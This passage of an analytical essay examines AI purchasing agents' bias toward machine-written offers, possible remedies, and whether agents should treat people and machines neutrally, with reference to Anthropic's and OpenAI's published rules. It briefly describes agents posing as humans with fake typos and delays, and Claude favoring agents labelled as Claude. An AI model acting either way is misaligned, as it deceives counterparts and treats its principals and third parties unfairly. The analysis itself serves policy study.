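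More forceful fixes can also reverse correct judgments. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a small Llama model that often preferred its own news summaries to GPT-3.5's. A panel of other models decided which summary was better. When the researchers adjusted Llama's internal activity while it judged, three of the four adjustments corrected 97 percent of the votes in which it had wrongly chosen its own summary. But they also reversed between 47 and 93 percent of the votes in which it had rightly chosen its own. Retraining the model corrected 49 percent of the wrong votes and reversed 11 percent of the right ones. A reminder about the bias corrected none of the wrong votes, although a similar instruction had helped in the hiring study.

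Anyone testing a fix for a purchasing agent's bias toward machines has to check that good machine-written offers still win, because an agent that rejected every machine-written offer would also show no such bias.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a gentler method, which corrects a model's stated confidence without changing the model. If an agent is 80 percent confident that buyers will prefer the machine-written offer in a pair, but buyers preferred it in only 55 percent of similar past cases, the method lowers the agent's confidence to about 55 percent. It corrects confidence for many groups of cases at once, such as pairs where one text is much longer. On five sets of comparisons, this reduced bias and made the models' judgments more accurate.

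The method has to learn from human verdicts, so it would copy any bad taste those people have. It also works best when each case comes with a group label. For offers, the label would show whether a machine wrote them, which sellers may not disclose. Without it, the method has to rely on clues in the text.

### Asking several models

Another approach is to let several unlike models vote. Voting works well when the models make different mistakes, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they often make the same ones. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k models' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about

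k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent votes. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, that is 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent.

Voting can even strengthen a preference that all the models share. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 89 percent of the time. If three models each did so independently, the majority would choose the machine's description

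0.89³ + 3 × 0.89² × 0.11 = 0.97,

or 97 percent of the time. The panel in the hiring study reduced bias because two of its three members had little or none. An operator should therefore choose panel members that pass a test for the preference, since different brand names are no guarantee.

### Hiding identity or proving it

Removing the label directly addresses the $1 that shopkeepers lose for being human, but an agent may still guess who sent an offer. In an experiment by Chae and colleagues, ten models selected story elements without writing any prose, and a simple program identified which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Real offers contain many more clues. An agent could probably tell a shopkeeper's reply from another agent's by its typos and how long it took to arrive. Hiding identity therefore works best when combined with rewriting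 offers and a waiting period.

Verification instead gives the agent proof that a seller is human, for example from a bank or an identity service. This makes sense if agents treat people well only when they are sure they are dealing with a person, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. If the agent prefers machines, such proof increases the disadvantage. An operator should test how its agents treat sellers they know are human before choosing an approach.

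Optional proof that a person is behind an account would soon become a requirement in practice. If people who supply proof get better prices, everyone who can supply it will, and agents will treat the rest as machines. People who lack the right documents or don't want to share them would then get worse prices. The proof also wouldn't show who is bargaining, since the person may have left that to an agent.

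The operator can avoid some of these problems by checking identities itself. A buyer needs to know that a seller exists, has a good delivery record and can be held responsible. The operator can confirm all of this without revealing whether the seller is a person or a machine.

### Comparing offers in batches

With a batch window, the market collects offers for a fixed time and then releases them together. Suppose the café owner will pay up to $24 for a teapot and asks for offers at 10:00.

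| Arrival | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | First shop's agent | $20 |
| 10:00:05 | Second shop's agent | $19 |
| 10:40 | Shopkeeper | $16 |

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays $20 at 10:00:02 if there is no window. With a one-hour window, it sees all three offers at 11:00 and can pay $16. The café owner then saves $4, minus any loss from waiting the hour. The shopkeeper, who would have accepted $12, gains $4 instead of nothing.

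The window removes only the advantage of speed. If the agent still values a machine's offer $1.50 more because of its style and label, a shopkeeper asking $19 would lose to a machine asking $20.

For a batching window to work, the operator has to shuffle the offers, or the agent may favor the first in the list. The operator should also keep offers sealed, or a fast agent could wait until the last second and undercut everyone. It also has to forbid offers that expire before the window closes, because sellers' agents could use them to force an early decision. Haggling needs a new window for every round, so batching suits single offers better.

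The right waiting time depends on the purchase. A café that needs a teapot by Friday can wait a day, which gives a shopkeeper time to answer after closing. Someone ordering a hot lunch can't wait an hour, so people who reply slowly will keep losing those sales.

Nobody seems to have tested a window for sealed offers in a market with both people and AI agents. Bansal and colleagues found that agents chose evenly among businesses when they could compare them side by side, but this supports a window only indirectly. A window could also hurt some people, because sealed offers would end the advantage patient traders had over fast robots in the Wuhan auctions.

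### Giving everyone an adequate agent

A free assistant addresses lack of skill better than it addresses the other causes of the disadvantage, but the assistant's quality matters too. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model lost more than a tenth of the price and didn't seem to notice, so they are unlikely to demand a better model.

A minimum standard could protect people whose agents bargain poorly. A tester could have each agent bargain over the same items against the same scripted opponent, and require it to get at least 90 percent of the surplus that the best agent gets. If the best agent gains $8 on a teapot, the minimum would be $7.20. The opponent has to stay fixed because two agents bargaining with each other can't both get most of the surplus. The minimum would have to rise as the best agents improve, or the standard would soon stop protecting people.

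Users should also know which model represents them, preferably with its test score, because a model's name means little to most people. Auditors need this information too, but the other side usually doesn't, and sharing it with them is riskier. Their agent might bargain harder against a model identified as weak, or favor its own brand, as Claude did in the experiment by Cassel and colleagues.

Giving everyone an AI assistant is a poor remedy for favoritism by purchasing agents. Anyone who writes without an assistant still loses the $0.50, so people would have to use AI to be treated equally. Even if the assistant is free, a shopkeeper has to learn to use it and may have to reveal the lowest price they would accept. If the market's operator supplies the assistant, that information goes to a company that may also work for the buyer. Correcting the purchasing agent should come first because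 it protects people whether or not they want an assistant.

### Keeping a human channel

Some people will do badly with any software, so marketplace operators could let them reach a member of staff. EU law already requires this for some decisions, but operators could offer it more widely. Staff would need access to the same stock and prices as the agents, and the power to accept an offer themselves, because passing messages to the agent that turned the person down would not help.

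The cost of the human channel depends on how many people use it. Suppose a market handles 10,000 offers a month, 5 percent of them come through the human channel, and each of those takes six minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour. The work would take 50 hours and cost $1,500, or 15 cents per offer when spread across all 10,000. If every seller switched to the human channel, the cost would rise to $3 per offer.

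A channel that gives people better results would also attract AI agents posing as people. The case for verification is stronger there than in the open market, because the operator could ask for proof that they are human only from those who want a human's time.

### Tested and untested remedies

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text | Preference for machine-like text | Tested on models' own answers: two-word edits helped, full rewriting backfired |
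| Correcting search tools | Preference for machine-like text | Tested on human and machine passages: large reductions, some loss of accuracy from retraining |
| Correcting the choosing model | Preference for machine-like text | Tested mainly on self-preference: strong adjustments also reversed good judgments |
| Voting by several models | Preference for machine-like text | Tested on résumés: helped when most members had little bias |
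| Hiding labels | Preference for counterparts believed to be machines | Tested on ratings of unlabeled work, but not on purchasing agents' prices |
| Verifying people | Doubt about who is human | Proposed |
| Batch windows | Speed | Proposed, with indirect support from simulated markets |
| Adequate agents for everyone | Skill | Partly tested: better agents got better prices, but no trial gave them to everyone in a mixed market |
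| Minimum standards and disclosure | Unequal agents | Proposed |
| Human channel | Any of these | Proposed for markets with AI agents |

Researchers have mostly tested changes to models, which doesn't require a market. But in the teapot example, slow replies cost shopkeepers three times as much as the preference for machine-like text. An operator could test whether this holds in a real market by giving a random half of purchases a one-hour window for replies, then comparing what buyers pay and who makes the sale in each half.

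## Should AI agents be neutral between people and machines, or put people first?

Hiding labels and holding offers for an hour would give a shopkeeper the same chance as a seller's agent. A human channel would go further by giving people something machines don't get. An operator choosing between these remedies needs to decide whether to treat people and machines equally or put people first.

### Two kinds of neutrality

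A neutrality norm forbids an agent to base a decision on whether the counterpart is a person or a machine. The weak form concerns only the identity label. Let x stand for everything else the agent knows about an offer, such as its price, wording and arrival time, and let d be the agent's decision. Weak neutrality requires

d(x, person) = d(x, machine)

for every x. If the agent is comparing two offers, swapping their labels must leave the same offer in first place.

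An agent can be weakly neutral and still turn down nearly everyone who writes without AI help, because x includes speed and machine-like prose, and the agent is allowed to reward both.

Strong neutrality also removes unjustified barriers of style and speed. The agent may weigh an offer's wording and arrival time only as much as they matter to its principal. If a day's delay costs a café $2, its agent may deduct $2 from the value of a late offer, but not $5. Strong neutrality therefore resembles a ban on unjustified disparate impact, while weak neutrality is closer to a ban on disparate treatment. Strong neutrality can also require some effort from the agent, such as waiting for slower replies or asking a seller for a missing detail.

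Under either norm, a person with a worse product or a higher price still loses the sale.

### Three ways to put people first

A human-first norm gives people some priority over machine counterparts. The mildest version favors a person only when two offers are equally good. Few offers are exactly equal, so the rule needs a margin, such as treating prices within 1 percent of each other as equal.

Another version gives people's interests extra weight. With a weight of 1.25, a person's $200 gain from a deal counts as much as a machine counterpart's $250 gain. Unlike a tie-break, this weighting can override a real difference between two offers.

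Guaranteeing every person a minimum level of service avoids ranking people against machines. The minimum might be an answer within an hour and a way to complete a deal without AI. Machines could still get faster service, as long as people got this minimum.

### One slot left

Suppose a dairy supplier has one delivery slot left for Friday, and its agent announces the slot at 10:00. Two seconds later, a café owner's agent asks for it. At 10:20, a baker asks for it by email, without AI help. Both customers would pay the same price, and each would lose $200 in sales without the milk. The supplier normally serves whoever asks first, but it would lose nothing by waiting until 11:00 to decide.

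| Norm | Who gets the slot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak neutrality | The café owner | The agent asked first, and a person who asked first would also have got the slot |
| Strong neutrality | Either, by drawing lots | Speed is worth nothing to the supplier here, and the requests are otherwise equal |
| Tie-break for people | The baker, if the supplier waits until 11:00 | Under first come, first served, there is no tie to break |
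| Extra weight for people | The baker, if the weight goes to whoever is asking | A weight of 1.25 makes the baker's $200 loss count as $250 |
| Guaranteed minimum | The café owner | The baker gets a prompt answer and can book the next free slot |

Getting to the front of a queue usually takes people some effort, and those who need something badly have more reason to make that effort. A request that arrives after two seconds shows only that the customer has an agent. The supplier might defend first come, first served as fair because people accept queues in many parts of life, but a person's place in those queues usually reflects need in a way that an agent's speed doesn't.

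A tie-break helps the baker only if the supplier also stops rewarding speed, so in fast markets this human-first norm depends on strong neutrality.

Now suppose the café owner would lose $240 without the milk, and the supplier wants to send it where it is needed most. The café owner gets the slot under both strong neutrality and the tie-break. With a weight of 1.25, the baker's $200 loss counts as $250, so the baker gets the slot and the café owner loses $240.

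### The person behind the agent

An AI agent that orders milk for a café owner is acting for a person. A norm that favors human requesters over AI agents therefore puts one person ahead of another because of how they sent the request.

The best argument for neutrality is that a human-first norm would put people who need an agent behind people who can manage without one. The café owner may be blind and use an agent because the supplier's website doesn't work with a screen reader. Other people delegate because they write poorly in the local language or can't answer messages while they work. In some places, a supplier with a human-first policy might face a disability discrimination claim.

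A supplier could make an exception for people who need an agent because of a disability. Those people would then have to tell every supplier about their disability to get equal treatment, and the exception wouldn't cover someone who uses an agent because they are busy.

The supplier could instead give the extra weight to whoever would benefit from the deal. That protects the café owner but removes most of the norm's effect, since nearly every agent works for somebody. In the original case, both losses would count as $250, so the baker would have no priority. The norm would still matter if an agent acted for a large company, but then the real contest would be between a small business and a big one. A rule based on business size would address that more directly.

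Weak neutrality doesn't treat people who use agents and people who don't equally well either. Under a rule that ignored labels, disabled people who can't use an agent would lose to agents' faster requests. Strong neutrality better protects both people who use agents and people who don't.

### Which norm is easiest to check?

An auditor can test weak neutrality by swapping the labels and checking whether the result changes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, gives a small example of this. A user asks the model to score a geometry proof by a student named Mike, then submits the identical proof under the name Maria. The model violates the rules if it gives Mike 5 and Maria 4.5.

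Such a test is useful because models don't always ignore labels by default. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, AI majorities swayed models more than human majorities did. Labeling the other participants as safety-aligned changed how often models followed them, but the effects of group membership remained. Reassuring facts about a counterpart may therefore not be enough to make an agent neutral.

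A tie-break is nearly as easy to check, since the person should win every time two offers match. If the rule gives extra weight to people's interests, an auditor can raise the machine's gain until the machine wins, but needs to know how large a gain that should take. A guaranteed minimum may be the easiest to check, because a log of reply times would reveal most violations. Strong neutrality is the hardest, since the auditor has to work out how much speed and style are worth to the principal. Ease of checking is therefore an argument for weak neutrality, but not for neutrality in general.

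There is also a case against relying too much on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that clear rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. But because rules can't anticipate every situation, it generally favors good judgment, except where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Deals between strangers' agents often involve a risk of manipulation, which is a good reason for at least one firm rule about labels.

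### Who pays for the priority?

An agent has different duties to its principal than to everyone else. Askell and Carlsmith describe principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude need not do either for third parties, but it should still give weight to their interests.

Weak neutrality fits easily with both duties. A purchasing agent that ignores an irrelevant label costs its principal nothing and may save money. Strong neutrality also requires little sacrifice, because it lets the agent count any real loss from waiting.

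Favoring people can be expensive. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses a person's offer over a machine's whenever it costs up to 5 percent more. A chain of cafés buying 1,000 teapots at $20 each could then pay up to $1,000 more for identical goods. Unless the chain has agreed to this, the agent is misspending the chain's money, just as it would be if it paid extra to deal with machines.

The objection is much weaker if the principal chooses the norm. Many shoppers already pay more to support a local shop, and a café owner could tell an agent to do the same. A developer that built this preference into its model without disclosing it would make that choice for millions of people.

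Voluntary choices may not be enough to protect people, though. A supplier that put people first while its competitors served agents in seconds could lose many customers. A law would spread that cost across all suppliers and let the public debate how much priority people should have.

### Would putting people first prevent a gradual loss?

The main practical argument for putting people first is that neutrality leaves the capability gap between people and AI agents in place, so people's losses could build up even if every decision is fair. This is a reconstruction of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment might imply for individual deals.

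A tie-break could offset a small gap if ties were common. Suppose people win 45 percent of the deals in which one offer is clearly better, and ties make up 10 percent of all deals. If people win every tie, their overall share is

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505.

With the tie-break, people's share is just over half, compared with 45.5 percent if the agent splits ties evenly. But it falls to 46.1 percent if only 2 percent of deals are ties. An agent that can compare offers in great detail will find few ties, so the supplier or a regulator would have to set a wide margin within which offers count as ties. The wider the margin, the more the tie-break costs the principal.

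A human-first norm may also help the wrong people. It would give a rich customer who writes their own emails priority over a poor customer who uses a free agent. Taxes and competition rules can address the worry that a few owners of AI systems will collect most of the profits, because they can target those owners without putting everyone who delegates to an agent at a disadvantage.

The argument works better for a guaranteed minimum. If people can always get an answer and complete a deal in a market, they can return to it if their agents fail them or become too expensive. The minimum keeps them from being shut out completely, though it doesn't guarantee them half the sales, and people who use agents lose little.

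### Do machines have interests that count?

The moral argument for putting people first can also rest on the view, held by many philosophers, that only a being capable of experience has interests of its own. If today's AI agents experience nothing, only the person an agent represents can be wronged when it loses a deal. People's interests should then come before anything a machine appears to want.

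That conclusion is hard to dispute if the premise is true, but it settles very few market decisions. The café owner's agent is asking for milk on someone else's behalf, so the supplier is comparing the needs of two people. The supplier can be neutral between a person and an agent without assuming they have equal moral status, because their status may have no bearing on who should get the milk.

The argument would matter more if an agent wanted something for itself, such as computing time to keep running. Askell and Carlsmith say they are uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, or could in the future. Someone who shares that uncertainty might give a machine's interests less weight than a person's. For example, a 10 percent chance that they matter equally could justify giving the machine's interests a tenth of the weight.

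This approach still puts one person ahead of one machine, but enough copies of the agent would outweigh the person. Eleven copies, at 0.1 each, would have a combined weight of 1.1. Whoever could afford to run more copies could then win any contest. It is also unclear whether eleven copies of the same program have eleven sets of interests.

A tie-break or guaranteed minimum for people avoids some of this difficulty, because neither requires deciding exactly how much weight machines should get. Someone who thinks AI might matter morally could accept both as temporary rules, since people's interests are much more certain. Permanent priority would be harder to defend if better evidence showed that AI systems could suffer.

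### Agents that pose as people

Any rule that puts people first gives agents a reason to pose as people. If suppliers gave the last slot to human customers, the café owner's agent could add a few typos and wait ten minutes before asking, to seem human. Suppliers would then have to demand proof of identity, which has its own problems, or give priority to any agent that could imitate a person.

A developer's honesty rules would offer some protection. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. A Claude agent that followed this rule wouldn't claim to be human to get the milk. But an agent from another developer might, and the honest agent's principal would then lose out.

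Weak neutrality removes the reward for pretending to be human, and an agent can apply it without knowing who is human. A guaranteed minimum gives agents less reason to pretend than the other human-first norms do, because agents rarely need slower service from a member of staff. An agent might still pretend if staff could offer better terms, so the supplier should offer the same terms with or without staff.

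### What developers' published rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directly addresses AI counterparts. It uses "principal" more broadly than economists do, to cover Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude and the users who talk with it. Any other party is a "non-principal", such as an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that negotiates for one person while Claude negotiates for another.

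When the other side in a negotiation is human, Claude should be honest and considerate toward that person without representing their interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. Claude should care about people's wellbeing whether or not they are courteous, so the rules put people first in this small way.

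Anthropic's general principle is closer to neutrality. Claude should apply the same core values and judgment to AI systems as to humans in the same role, "while still remaining sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs". Anthropic doesn't specify which differences are relevant. Slow replies might be one, which would support holding the delivery slot open for the baker, and moral status might be another, which could support a tie-break. Claude's behavior may also differ from the principle. In Cassel and colleagues' experiment, it shared more with agents labeled as Claude than with agents labeled as GPT.

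How a request arrives can affect how much Claude owes the sender. If the baker uses the supplier's chat window, the baker is a user. The café owner's agent could be a user too, because Anthropic assigns roles by a party's place in the conversation, whether that party is a person or an AI. Operators can limit how Claude helps users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with. If Claude reads both requests in the supplier's email inbox, the senders are non-principals, and these guarantees don't clearly apply.

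Under OpenAI's fairness rule, a model helping users make decisions shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits, unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI doesn't list being human among these traits. Models should also ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases, which would support weak neutrality if the identity label is irrelevant to the decision. Extending the rule to AI agents is an interpretation, since the published example concerns two students.

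Under the *Model Spec*, models should also consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret instructions, and favor actions that cause little disruption to people who aren't users. OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It doesn't define the phrase, but a market that shut out everyone without an agent might qualify. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and how models handle false premises, and mention no change to the treatment of third parties or other agents.

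In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also gives a reason for not letting models adopt a human-first norm by themselves. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that models should follow the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue that goal autonomously. If the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

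That is a fair objection to a hidden preference for people, but a developer can't avoid moral choices by leaving the norm out. If models favor machine-written offers, releasing them uncorrected also affects who wins. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone can't settle such tradeoffs and argues that explicit public rules make them easier to debate. A sentence in its *Model Spec* about human and machine counterparts would fit that approach, and the tests OpenAI publishes for the document could include a case that swaps the two labels.

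Both companies leave many of these decisions to whoever deploys the agent. Suppose the dairy supplier tells its agent to answer automated requests first because they take less work to process. Claude would probably comply, since Anthropic tells it to follow restrictive or unusual instructions when they plausibly have a legitimate business reason and the potential for harm is low. OpenAI also aims to give developers broad latitude. A supplier that wants to treat the baker fairly should therefore write its own instructions. It could tell the agent to hold all requests until 11:00, ignore who or what sent them, draw lots between equal requests, and answer the baker by noon.
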